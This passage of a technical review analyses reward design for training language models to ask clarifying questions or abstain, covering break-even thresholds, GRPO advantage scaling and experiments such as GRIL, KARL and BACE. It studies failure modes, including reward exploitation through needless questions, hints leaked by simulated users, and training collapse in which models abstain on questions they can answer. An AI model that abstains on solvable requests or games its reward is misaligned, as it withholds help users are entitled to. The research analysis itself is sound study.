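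A reply without a question therefore receives a reward of less than 1. A poor question in the right format gets 1 and a good one gets 2. The reward doesn't depend on p or q, so it has no break-even point either. The prompt tells the model to decide whether a question is necessary, but the model always scores lower if it doesn't ask one.

Such a model didn't pester people in the published test, though one might expect it to. Acikgoz and colleagues tested it with simulated users who booked hotels, trains and restaurants, with goals from the MultiWOZ dialogue collection. Training raised the share of completed tasks from 25.6% to 46.2% and shortened the average conversation from 8.12 turns to 5.82. A version trained on pairs of better and worse dialogues did about as well, with 45.7% of tasks completed and an average of 5.92 turns. Presumably a good question early on prevented several turns of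 confusion later.

Shorter conversations can still include needless questions, however, and Acikgoz and colleagues don't report how often the model asks questions when a request is already clear. They acknowledge that the reward doesn't penalize excessive questions and that, in other settings, this could encourage the model to exploit the reward by asking long or repetitive questions. The lack of a penalty also makes their excerpts from the model's reasoning hard to interpret. Early in training, the model wrongly concluded that it had all the information it needed. Later it wrote that it should confirm the user's travel plans "to avoid any mix-ups". Acikgoz and colleagues see this as a growing ability to judge whether the information is sufficient. It may be, but the reward would have encouraged the same change even if the model's early conclusion had been correct.

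The judge in *Reasoning While Asking* has a related limitation, since its instructions cover the user's intent, usefulness and clarity, but not whether the question was needed. When Chen and colleagues kept the helpfulness rating but dropped the efficiency term, the number of turns rose to 2.63, the highest of all their variants, which they describe as a tendency to over-ask. A judge can rate each question as helpful even if the whole conversation becomes tiresome.

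Judges also agree less about questions than about answers. Zhao and colleagues had three language models score the same 50 conversations. Any two of them agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 96–98% of cases, but they agreed on the scores for earlier turns in only 60–80%. So the choice between adding and deducting 0.8 for a question depends on the less reliable judgement.

### A heavy penalty for needless questions

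Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, designed a reward that can penalize a model for asking. Their method, GRIL, uses arithmetic word problems, and the researchers delete a sentence containing a necessary number from some of them. In one example, a woman earns $3 an hour, and double that at weekends. She works five hours on each weekday, and the question is how much she earns in a week. An untrained model wrote that it needed her weekend hours, then assumed four a day and answered $123. A trained model stopped and reported insufficient information. The program then supplied the missing fact, three hours a day, and the model correctly answered $111.

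The reward depends on whether the problem is complete:

- Incomplete problem: 0.3 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.7 × 1(correct)
- Complete problem: 1(correct) − 2 × 1(needless request)

The symbol n is the number of turns the model uses before it asks. The model receives a reward of 1 if it asks at once and then solves the problem, or 0.85 if it tries an answer first.

If the model recognizes that a problem is complete, L = 0 and c = 2. Asking a question would then have to raise its accuracy by more than 2 to increase the reward, which is impossible. Difficulty alone therefore gives the model no incentive to ask, even when its estimated chance of answering correctly is low.

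Usually, though, the model isn't certain whether something is missing. Call the chance of that u, and assume for simplicity that the model can solve any complete problem. Asking at once earns 1 with probability u and 1 − 2 = −1 otherwise, or 2u − 1 on average. Answering first, and asking only if the program rejects the answer, earns 0.85u + (1 − u). Asking first is better when

u > 2 / 2.15 ≈ 0.93

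With a penalty of 0.1 instead of 2, the threshold would be 0.40. The penalty of 2 makes the model wait until it is nearly sure, and waiting loses little reward because a failed first attempt on an incomplete problem loses only 0.15.

Qiu and colleagues tested two models on equal numbers of complete and incomplete problems. They report recall (the share of incomplete problems that the model flagged) and precision (the share of flagged problems that really were incomplete). With equal numbers of each, these two figures also give the share of complete problems that the model flagged by mistake:

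| Model | Recall | Precision | Complete problems flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, before | 0.419 | 0.951 | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, after | 0.861 | 0.961 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, before | 0.756 | 0.968 | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after | 0.886 | 0.981 | 1.7% |

The smaller model found twice as many gaps and raised only slightly more false alarms, while the larger one found more gaps and raised fewer false alarms. Accuracy also rose on the ordinary, complete problems in GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic problems, from 52.0% to 69.7% for the smaller model and from 77.1% to 83.7% for the larger.

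GRIL trains a narrow kind of clarification. The model writes "insufficient information" in the space for its answer, which could equally be an abstention. In a test where the user replied with something like "I don't know", training raised the smaller model's success rate from 62.5% to 86.7%, because the model had learned to stop instead of inventing a number.

GSM-MC is another benchmark of arithmetic problems with missing information, derived from GSM8K. Reinforcement learning with heuristic information built into the reward raised Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy on it from 0.15% to 73.98%, which shows that small models can learn to notice when information is missing. But a score on incomplete problems doesn't measure how often the model would ask for clarification on complete ones.

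### Training sets with no clear requests

The four rewards differ most in how they treat a clear request that the model can answer. The table compares the score for answering correctly right away with the score for giving the same answer after one unnecessary question.

| Method | Direct answer | Needless question first | Training data | Asks on clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | −2.0 | 0.2 | Only altered requests | 37.5% and 50% (0% before) |
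| Chen and colleagues | S | S to 2S | Requests that start out ambiguous | 29.5% |
| Acikgoz and colleagues | Less than 1 | 1 or 2 | Only dialogues solved by asking | Not reported |
| Qiu and colleagues | 1 | −1 | Half complete, half incomplete | 3.5% and 1.7% (2.2% and 2.5% before) |

Even if the reward formula penalizes needless questions, the penalty has little effect when few training requests are clear. Suppose a share s of the requests is clear and a needless question loses d points. A model that asks only when necessary outscores a model that always asks by s × d per request on average. In GRIL, s is one half and d is 2, so the difference is one point. If Qiu and colleagues had trained only on incomplete problems, s would have been 0 and the two models would have scored the same, because no conversation would have triggered the penalty.

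GRPO can't make up for the missing examples. When a request is incomplete, the attempts that ask tend to score higher than the rest of their group. If every request in the training set is incomplete, "always ask first" works as well as "ask when something is missing" and is simpler to learn. The preference data in *SpeakRL* are biased the same way. Both dialogues in each pair have the same goal, but only the better one contains clarifying questions, and the other fails.

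Qiu and colleagues use an even mix of complete and incomplete problems because, they warn, training on incomplete problems alone would bias the model towards treating every problem as incomplete, while training on complete ones alone would give it no examples from which to learn to ask. The ask rates in the table fit this warning but support it only weakly, since the methods also differ in their penalties, models and test questions, and one of the rates probably comes from eight tasks. To separate the effect of the data from that of the penalty, a trainer would have to keep the reward fixed and vary only the share of clear requests.

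### Simulated users who know the answer

Adding clear requests helps only if the reply to a needless question is useless. If the simulated user knows the solution and reveals part of it, as probably happened with the islands of Micronesia, the model can learn to ask questions when it doesn't know the answer, even when the request is clear.

The simulated user in *Reasoning While Asking* is open to this problem. Its instructions have a field for what the user wants, and this may hold either the complete request or a reference answer. They also tell it not to copy this material directly, which still allows it to hint. Chen and colleagues report how accuracy on three standard sets of questions depends on who replies:

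| Set-up | TriviaQA | SQuAD | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no user | 19.8% | 6.2% | 60.1% |
| Trained, self-play | 20.1% | 7.0% | 60.8% |
| Trained, Llama 3.1 8B as the user | 25.6% | 22.9% | 60.2% |
| Trained, GPT-4o mini as the user | 45.5% | 35.9% | 62.5% |

SQuAD questions refer to a passage of text, so a model that lacks the passage has good reason to ask for clarification. TriviaQA questions test general knowledge, and someone who asks one usually wants the answer. Yet accuracy more than doubled when GPT-4o mini played the user. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model detects gaps in its information and uses feedback to fill them. Here the model probably lacks knowledge, and the reply supplies information that a real user wouldn't have.

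If training used this set-up with L = 0, asking would be worthwhile whenever the penalty for asking was below about 0.26, the difference between the first and last rows. At L = 1, the limit would be 0.51. In both cases, the model would have a very strong incentive to ask about perfectly clear questions.

These figures come closest to measuring leakage in this work, but they don't isolate it. GPT-4o mini answers 81.4% of the TriviaQA questions correctly by itself, so it could help the model without seeing a reference answer. A direct test would use the same simulated user with and without the reference, on clear questions only, and check whether models trained with the user that sees the reference ask more clarifying questions.

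Help from the user made little difference on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. On a question about letters Queen Victoria wrote in 1839, the model chose one option and kept to it after the simulated user suggested another. Chen and colleagues call this "knowledge stubbornness". The conversation is also strange, because the user suggests an answer to the exam question they asked.

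A similar leak can occur before reinforcement learning begins. To give their model its first examples of asking questions, Chen and colleagues took reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and found the sentences where its word predictions were least certain. They had GPT-4o mini insert a question and a user's reply at those points. Where the reasoning included several options, GPT-4o mini was instructed to have the user choose one that matched the final answer. Some of these options may concern how to solve the problem rather than what the user wants, and in those examples the user resolves the uncertainty by choosing the right solution.

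Trainers can close this route by limiting what the simulated user reveals. Zhao and colleagues tell theirs to reveal missing details only when the model asks for them. GRIL goes further. Its program returns the deleted sentence if the problem is incomplete and otherwise replies only that the model needs nothing more, so no reply can make a complete problem easier. But in the preprint of their paper, Qiu and colleagues note that the program always supplies the correct premise, whereas real users may refuse, be unsure or give only part of it. When they mixed irrelevant remarks into the replies, the smaller trained model solved 47.2% of the problems, compared with 61.6% in the main test on GSM8K problems.

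## How training reinforces or suppresses a safe action

The break-even points compare average rewards, but reinforcement learning works from a few sampled attempts at a time and adjusts parameters that the model uses for every request. A trained model may therefore ask, answer or abstain much more often than would maximise its reward. One cause is the way GRPO scales reward differences within a group of attempts. A habit learned on hard requests can also spread to easy ones, and training can't reinforce an action the model never tries.

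### Two groups of four

The two groups below are invented examples, with advantages calculated from the GRPO formula. In each group, three attempts answer a clear request directly and one asks a question first. The penalties are L = 1 and c = 0.1 unless the table gives another value.

| Group | Rewards | Advantage of a correct direct answer | Advantage of a wrong direct answer | Advantage of the attempt that asked |
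|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, easy request | 1, 1, 1, 0.9 | +0.58 | none in group | −1.73 |
| A with c = 0.01 | 1, 1, 1, 0.99 | +0.58 | none in group | −1.73 |
| A with c = 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| B, hard request | 1, 1, −1, 0.9 | +0.62 | −1.73 | +0.50 |
| B with L = 4 | 1, 1, −4, 0.9 | +0.59 | −1.73 | +0.55 |

In group A, the mean reward is 0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.043. The attempt that asked is 0.075 below the mean, so its advantage is −0.075/0.043 = −1.73. Reducing c to 0.01 makes both the distance and the standard deviation ten times smaller, so the advantage stays the same, as it would for any positive c. However, implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, so the advantage would shrink toward zero if c were small enough. If the algorithm only subtracted the mean, the advantage would be −0.075 with the larger penalty and −0.0075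 with the smaller one.

When c = 0, all four rewards are equal, so the group produces no update. If the model already tends to ask about easy requests, these groups won't reduce that tendency.

The scaling applies to any small difference in reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that dividing by the standard deviation can magnify very small differences to around one, even when they are only noise. Removing the division from a GRPO run that used a learned reward model raised the win rate on creative writing from 61.1% to 68.1%, but made little difference in mathematics, where answers scored exactly 0 or 1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a similar case in recommender systems, where an item that one of 40 people named could earn the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. A fixed question penalty isn't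 noisy, so magnifying it gives the model a clear signal. But a judge's rating of how helpful a question was can vary at random, and a random difference of 0.05 in group A would also become a large advantage.

In group B, the attempt that asked gets a positive advantage because one direct answer was wrong. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so the three direct answers together get −0.50. The update makes the two correct answers more likely, but overall it moves the model from answering immediately towards asking. Raising L from 1 to 4 barely changes the result because the larger penalty also increases the standard deviation.

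One such group doesn't show that asking is reinforced on average. If the request is clear and the simulated user's reply adds nothing, an attempt that asks will be wrong as often as a direct answer. Suppose both are right two thirds of the time. Across all possible groups of one question and three direct answers, the question's average advantage is about −0.41. GRPO therefore discourages useless questions even about hard requests, although individual groups will reward them by luck. Such a question is reinforced consistently only if it improves the answer, for example by getting a hint from the simulated user.

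### A threshold that depends on the group

Now suppose that the reply always leads to a correct answer. With L = 1 and c = 0.1, asking then has a higher expected reward whenever p is below 0.95. GRPO with groups of four has a lower threshold:

| Attempts in the group that ask | p below which the average update favours asking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.50 |

At p = 0.90, for example, asking earns 0.90 and answering earns 0.80. But in 73% of groups, all three direct answers are correct, and the one question gets an advantage of −1.73 for scoring 0.1 less than they do. In most of the other groups, one direct answer is wrong and scores two points less than a correct one, but the question gets only +0.50. The question's average advantage is −1.11, so the update makes the model less likely to ask, even though asking has the higher expected reward.

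If the algorithm subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the threshold is 0.95 in all three cases. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces the main difference between these three popular algorithms to how they handle the standard deviation, so the choice of algorithm can affect how often a model asks. Larger groups reduce the discrepancy. With division and eight attempts, one of which asks, the threshold is about 0.76.

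With small groups of sampled responses, GRPO's scaling favours direct answers over clarifying questions on requests the model would usually get right, even when the reward itself slightly favours asking.

Scaling by group also means that changing the reward for one action affects the others. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger reward for abstaining on hard questions. This raised the mean of each group that contained an abstention, so correct answers in the same group received smaller advantages. Compared with the unmodified reward, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points, while the F1 score for abstention rose by only 0.15. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences may be chance, but the effect on the advantages follows from the formula. A bonus for asking would similarly weaken the signal for correct direct answers.

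### How abstaining can take over

Abstaining is the safe action with the most developed theory. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study a reward that gives 1 for a correct answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained on this reward drifts towards abstaining on every question, including those it can answer, instead of settling at the threshold of L/(1 + L).

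They treat the choice as a gate. The model answers with probability a, which depends on an internal number v through a = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). Training changes v in response to the reward. It also applies an anchor, which is a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and has weight β. If v₀ is the original value of v, the combined push on v from one request is

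a(1 − a) × [ (1 + L)p − L − β(v − v₀) ]

The first part of the bracket, (1 + L)p − L, is the expected reward for answering compared with abstaining. The second, β(v − v₀), is the pull back towards the original model. Both are multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. Researchers already knew that this factor weakens the reward's influence. Che and colleagues add that it equally weakens the pull towards the original model, which is supposed to stop the model from drifting.

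The fading wouldn't matter much if each request had its own v. The sign of the bracket would still point the right way, and with a small β almost every request would end up on the correct side of the threshold. The collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average, which means that the average p is below L/(1 + L).
- The requests share a bounded readout. The model uses common parameters to decide whether to answer different requests, and the signal that separates easy from hard requests can vary only within fixed limits. Pressure to abstain on hard questions then also lowers the chance of answering easy ones.
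- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training. Che and colleagues' remedy removes this condition by having the model always answer and report its confidence, and applying a threshold only after training.

The collapse is easy to miss. Suppose L = 4.5, which makes the threshold 0.82, and that 80% of the questions are hard, with p = 0.25, and 20% are easy, with p = 0.95. Answering everything earns −2.36 on average, abstaining from everything earns 0, and the best policy, which answers only the easy questions, earns 0.15. A model that collapses into always abstaining has therefore achieved about 94% of the possible improvement over answering everything. The reward curve also looks like successful training, since Che and colleagues show that the average reward in a collapse rises towards zero roughly as 1/t, where t is training time.

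The anchor can't prevent the collapse because its total penalty is limited. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, complete abstention has a KL divergence of about 2.1. Even with β = 0.05, at the high end of the usual range, that deducts only about 0.1 points. The model may eventually recover by learning to separate the easy questions and answering them again, but this can take far longer than a normal training run.

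Dividing by the standard deviation adds a second problem. When the model answers less than about once per group, most groups contain at most one answer, and all the other rewards are 0. In a group of four, a single correct answer then gets +1.73 and a single wrong one gets −1.73, whatever the value of L. The update reinforces answering whenever p is above 1/2, so the learned threshold moves from L/(1 + L) to 1/2. At L = 4.5, the model is trained to answer questions with p between 0.50 and 0.82, although answering them loses points on average.

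When answers are more common, the threshold is again L/(1 + L), and training pushes the model away from answering the same questions. The two effects balance when the model answers roughly once per group. For these questions, group size therefore determines how often the model abstains, and the penalty has little effect. Some algorithms discard groups in which every reward is equal and sample new ones to replace them. Che and colleagues show that this doesn't prevent the collapse, because the expected movement per sampled attempt stays the same.

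### A model that stops answering questions it can solve

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, using short factual questions. The training set was 80% hard questions, which the model got right 15–35% of the time, and 20% easy ones, which it got right at least 90% of the time. Each reply had to begin with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly. They trained with L = 4.5 and an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's scaling couldn't have caused the result.

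In three runs of the smaller model, the median probability of answering 500 easy questions that were not in the training set fell from 1.000 to below 0.008 within ten training steps, and to 0.00002 or less by step 8,000. The model still knew most of the answers, since it was right 94–97% of the time when forced to answer.

In a control run, the hard questions contributed no reward signal, with everything else unchanged. The median remained at 1.000 in all three repetitions, which is good evidence that pressure from the hard questions had caused the collapse on the easy ones. At the end of training, the collapsed models had a reward gradient of zero and an anchor gradient of nearly zero, while the reward gradient in the control had a size of 108.

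The 7B model, which was trained once, was more cautious from the start. When it could abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it was able to answer. Its probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps and stayed around 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. It recovered some time between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The median returned to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so the model still declined many questions it could have answered.

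The experiments showing that the threshold shifts to 1/2 are more limited. Che and colleagues confirmed the shift by enumerating possible groups and by training a four-parameter gate on the 1.5B model's output, but they did not train the whole model. They also chose the mix of questions to meet the first condition, and both models belong to one family. Refusals in ordinary language, without a fixed symbol, remain untested.

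The first condition may be common for hard questions. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, uses L = 1, and Che and colleagues note that only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero when it launched in 2025. Newer models may do better. But some models trained with this kind of reward have not collapsed. TruthRL and TIAR both used L = 1, and Che and colleagues suggest that the training data for these models may not have met the condition. Pan and colleagues trained for only 20 steps, but that is twice as long as the collapse took in Che and colleagues' experiments.

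### Groups with no correct answer

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, using ordinary GRPO with L = 1, free-form replies and eight attempts per question. Accuracy dropped early in training in every configuration they tried. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. All the rewards were then 0, and learning stopped.

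Gao and colleagues attribute this "abstention trap" to early training, when most groups that mix abstentions with other replies contain no correct answer. If three attempts are wrong and one abstains, the abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. The abstention would get the same advantage for any reward above the −1 given to wrong answers.

Their method uses a reward that depends on the group. If any attempt is correct, abstaining scores −1, the same as an error. If none is correct, abstaining scores +1. Training has two stages, and in the first, half the questions use a simple reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions then have equal rewards and no effect. The results on Natural Questions were as follows, with the last column calculated from the others as the correct share minus the wrong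 share:

| Model and training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Llama, reward 1 or 0 | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| Llama, reward 1, 0 or −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted only | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen, reward 1 or 0 | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% | −26.0 |
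| Qwen, reward 1, 0 or −1 | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

The last column makes the comparison more mixed. KARL gives more correct answers than the fixed reward for both models, and it does better on a reliability measure, taken by Gao and colleagues from earlier work, that penalises excessive abstention. But on the score that the fixed reward was meant to maximise, the fixed reward did better for Qwen and only slightly worse for Llama. The fixed reward therefore favoured much of the abstention, given how often the models were wrong. Complete abstention at the small batch size is harder to defend, because the models could answer many of the questions.

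The fixed reward can also keep a model from improving by pushing it toward a safe action early in training. The untrained Llama lost points by answering, so abstaining earned more from the start. After training with the simple reward, the same model got 56.3% of the questions right, enough to gain points by answering all of them. A break-even calculation uses the model's current p, but training can raise p if the model keeps answering. Asking questions often could also hold back improvement if the model comes to rely on replies instead of learning to answer clear requests itself.

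### From abstaining to asking

Asking resembles abstaining in that the model chooses it instead of risking an immediate answer. The fading factor a(1 − a) comes from this choice and not from anything special about abstention. If asking replaces abstaining in the formula, the push towards answering becomes

a(1 − a) × [ (1 + L)(p − q) + c − β(v − v₀) ]

Che and colleagues tested only abstention, so applying their result to questions is an inference. For questions, the first condition would be that asking gets a higher average reward than answering over the training set. Clarification training often meets this condition by design. Suppose that 80% of the requests are ambiguous, with p = 0.50 and q = 0.95, that the rest are clear, with p = q = 0.95, and that L = 1 and c = 0.1. The average reward is 0.18 for always answering, 0.80 for always asking, and 0.82 for asking only about the ambiguous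 requests. A model that learned to ask about everything would gain 97% of the possible improvement, and its reward curve would look excellent. GRPO makes this outcome less likely than one would expect from the averages, because the scaling in group A greatly magnifies the small loss from asking about an easy request.

An abstention ends the conversation with a reward of 0, while a question continues it, and the final answer can earn as much as 1 − c. In a group full of wrong answers, training therefore reinforces an abstention automatically, but it reinforces a question only if the question leads to a better result. If the three direct answers in a group of four score −1 and the attempt that asked is also wrong, that attempt scores −1.1 and gets an advantage of −1.73. The exception is stalling with free questions. Where that earns the same as abstaining, Che and colleagues' account should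 apply to it almost unchanged.

Because the conversation continues after a question, GRPO can also learn from a group in which every attempt asks. Some attempts will still end in correct answers and others in wrong ones, so GRPO can reinforce better questions and better use of the replies. But it can't learn from such a group whether to ask at all, because every attempt made the same choice and their advantages add up to zero. To change that choice, the group needs at least one direct answer for comparison.

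### A model that never asks

Training can also fail to reinforce asking if the model rarely or never asks at the start. If it asks in 1% of its attempts, only about 4% of groups of four attempts contain a question. At 0.1%, the figure is 0.4%. If it never asks, rewarding good questions has no direct effect, because GRPO only reinforces what the model has written. Larger groups are more likely to include a rare action (at the 1% rate, 47% of groups of 64 would contain a question), but they don't help when the action's probability is practically zero.

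Gao and colleagues tested a version of their method in which the first stage used only the simple reward, which scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer. The model stopped abstaining during that stage. The second stage rewarded abstaining whenever a group contained no correct answer, but the model produced no abstentions to reward. It finished with an abstention rate of zero and 44.5% wrong answers, compared with 16.7% wrong answers for the full method.

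Without suitable preparation, models can also fail to learn to refuse. *RULE* (2025) describes a way to train models to refuse questions about material they are supposed to forget. In one test, the researchers skipped the usual fine-tuning on refusals. Instead, they used a written instruction to get the first refusals, then removed it during reinforcement learning. The model refused too few of the questions it should have refused. The researchers attributed this to removing the instruction, which left the model without a constant cue to associate with refusing.

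Researchers who train clarifying models therefore often teach them to ask before reinforcement learning begins. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on reasoning with inserted questions and replies. This step taught the model to ask, and they left it to GRPO to optimise whether a question is necessary. Khebour and Krishnaswamy likewise began every reinforcement-learning run in their shopping game from a model that had already learned to ask.

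This preparation can create the reverse problem. If the examples teach the model to ask in 99% of its attempts, only about 4% of GRPO's groups of four contain a direct answer. For a clear and easy request, the other 96% provide no evidence that the question was unnecessary. When a direct answer does appear, it scores higher than the questions only if c is above zero or the questions led to mistakes. If c is zero and the request is easy, the model can keep asking even though the reward never favoured asking.

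## Whether outcome rewards alone produce over-asking

Clarification training usually adds something to the outcome reward. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, for instance, adds two terms to a score for the overlap between the model's answer and the expected one. Testing whether outcome rewards alone cause over-asking requires scoring only the final answer, with at most a fixed deduction for each question or turn, and then counting the questions the model asks about clear requests. Two experiments nearly meet these conditions. In one, training led to too few questions, while in the other, the model gradually began to ask about problems that were complete.

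### How many questions a jacket needs

Khebour and Krishnaswamy built their shopping game from SIMMC 2.1, a collection of dialogues set in pictured shops. The model gets the dialogue so far and a list of the items the customer might mean, with the brand, price, customer rating, sizes and position of each. It doesn't get colours or patterns, so it may be unable to tell which item "the grey one" refers to. The model can ask about eleven attributes, including whether the item is in the left or right half of the scene.

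To find out how many questions each episode needs, the researchers used an oracle, a program with access to the right item. It asks about the attribute that best divides the remaining candidates, removes the ones that don't match the reply, and repeats until only the right item is left. In one episode with eight candidates, asking about the brand leaves five candidates, asking about the left or right half of the scene leaves two, and asking about the top or bottom half leaves one, so the episode needs three questions. Of the 2,483 test episodes, 1,701 need no question, 550 need one, 184 need two, and 48 need at least three or have no certain solution.

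The untrained model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a prompt that described it only as a shopping assistant. It asked a question in 51.9% of the episodes that needed none, but in only 26.1% of the ambiguous ones. It wasn't hedging, since on a separate set of 960 episodes, only 6 of the 368 opening replies that counted as questions asked which item the customer meant. The questions also lowered its reward to 0.486, compared with 0.584 when the same model was told to answer at once.

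### Training that led to too few questions

Khebour and Krishnaswamy first trained the model to imitate the oracle. They then continued from that point with three kinds of reinforcement learning, each run five times with L = 1 and c = 0.1:

| Training | Asks when no question is needed | Right number of questions when two are needed | Right number when three or more are needed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
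| None | 51.9% | 4.9% | 6.2% | 0.486 |
| Imitation | 0.0% | 89.1% | 66.7% | 0.938 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 0.0% | 70.2% | 35.0% | 0.926 |
| Imitation, then ArCHer | 0.0% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 0.918 |
| Imitation, then BACE | 0.0% | 85.3% | 83.3% | 0.940 |

None of the three methods brought back unnecessary questions, but two of them made the model stop asking too early. In one GRPO run, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training episodes. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the episodes that needed more, and its reward fell to 0.881. Models trained with ArCHer, which trains a second network to estimate the value of each utterance, mostly stopped one question short. In the episode with eight candidates, models trained with GRPO and ArCHer asked for the brand and the side of the scene, then picked the wrong one of the two remaining items.

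The results on the separate set of 960 episodes suggest a stronger drift. GRPO left a mean of 20.0% of the ambiguous episodes there without a question, with a standard deviation of 44.7 percentage points across the five runs, which is possible only if four runs always asked and one never did. This is hard to reconcile with the main test, where all five runs kept asking first questions, but both results are evidence against over-asking.

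GRPO's scaling may have contributed. Suppose two candidates remain after the first question. Three of the four attempts in a group ask again and then answer correctly, for a reward of 0.8 each, and the fourth guesses. A correct guess earns 0.9 and gets an advantage of +1.73, while a wrong guess earns −1.1 and gets −1.73. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the average update doesn't discourage guessing, even though guessing earns −0.1 on average. Chance could then move a run towards guessing. This can't be the full explanation, because the average update favours asking again once half of the attempts guess.

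### Training only the choice between asking and answering

Khebour and Krishnaswamy designed BACE to correct when the model asks questions without changing how it writes. At each turn, the imitation model writes one question and one answer. A smaller set of trained parameters, the chooser, estimates the reward each would lead to, and the program uses the one with the higher estimate. Reinforcement learning changes only the chooser.

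BACE's reward of 0.940 is practically the same as the 0.938 from imitation, and a BACE run took about five times as much computing time as a GRPO run. BACE's advantage is in the longer episodes, where it kept asking until one candidate was left. The comparison isn't entirely even, because BACE keeps a list of the remaining candidates and gives it to the chooser, while models trained by the other methods have to work out from the conversation which items the replies have ruled out.

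Over-asking appeared briefly in one of the shorter BACE runs. After the first round of reinforcement learning, the chooser asked in 98.5% of the episodes that needed no question. With only one candidate left, it typically estimated that asking was worth 0.03 more than answering, although a question at that point always loses 0.1. After the next round, the reward was back to its earlier level. In another run, the estimates for ambiguous episodes drifted so close together that the chooser alternated between asking in most of them and asking in none. Poor estimates caused both problems. The reward favoured neither mistake, and in the first run the next round of training on it corrected the over-asking.

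### Why the game can't show hedging

In this game, the penalty for a wrong answer barely affects when asking is best. With two candidates left, a question that separates them raises the chance of being right by 0.5, far above the break-even gain of c/(1 + L), which is at most 0.1 here for any L. With one candidate left, a question adds nothing. The best policy is therefore the same at L = 0 as at L = 100, so a model that perfectly maximizes its reward would never hedge.

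The game also makes clear requests very easy to recognise because their candidate list has only one item, so the model can decide whether to ask a first question by checking the list's length. It learned to do this almost perfectly by imitating the oracle on 150 episodes. Khebour and Krishnaswamy acknowledge that the decision would be harder for a system that has to find the candidates itself.

Finally, reinforcement learning began from a model that never asked unnecessary questions. GRPO makes no update when the model answers a clear request correctly, without asking, in all four attempts. The GRPO runs updated the model's parameters only 38 to 66 times in a pass over 11,035 episodes, presumably because this happened in most groups of four attempts. The experiment shows that an outcome reward with a small question penalty needn't create over-asking, but not whether the same reward would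 have removed the untrained model's needless questions, or what would have happened with clear requests that the model often got wrong.

### Questions to a teacher who knows the answer

In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B only on 2,000 clear, olympiad-level mathematics problems that contained all the information needed to solve them. The model acts as a student and has up to four turns. A second model, which can see the correct answer, acts as a teacher and replies to each turn with guidance. The conversation ends when the student solves the problem or runs out of turns.

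A correct solution earns 1 point, multiplied by 0.7 for each additional turn, and a failure earns 0. A wrong answer ends the conversation in the shop, but here the student only uses up a turn, as it would by asking a question, and gets a correction from the teacher. Since an attempt might also be right, a question is worthwhile only if the teacher's reply helps more than a correction would.

Suppose the student has two turns left. Let f be its chance of solving the problem after a correction, and q its chance after a reply to a question. Asking has the higher expected reward when

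0.7q > p + 0.7(1 − p)f

With p = 0.10 and f = 0.50, q has to be above 0.59, and raising p to 0.50 raises that threshold to 0.96. So this reward can favour questions about complete problems, but mainly those the student would rarely solve alone.

The model did learn to ask questions, but slowly. Cook and colleagues therefore added a preparatory stage called Q-priming. They collected practice conversations and, where the student's turn was wrong, sometimes replaced it with a question. The chance of a replacement was 0.75ᵗ on turn t, so questions were most common in early turns. The model wrote these questions after seeing the teacher's information, such as the correct solution, which helped make them useful. After fine-tuning on these conversations, the model kept asking questions throughout reinforcement learning and solved more problems than a model prepared on conversations without the added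 questions.

This is the best available evidence for the hypothesis. Even without the added questions, rewarding correct answers gradually led the model to ask questions about complete problems. Cook and colleagues chart the number of questions per conversation but don't discuss its size, so the strength of the effect is hard to compare with the other experiments. The model also asked its questions of a teacher who knew the solution and whose job was to help, which a person who gives a chatbot a difficult problem usually can't do. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to ask for help even when the request is clear, if help is available. The reward had no penalty for errors, so the result doesn't show that the model asked in order to avoid one.

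Cook and colleagues also tested the models on problems whose details the user revealed one at a time. After Q-priming and reinforcement learning, the model was more than five times as likely to ask a clarifying question as before, and it made far fewer premature attempts. Some of this increase must come from imitating the added questions rather than from the outcome reward.

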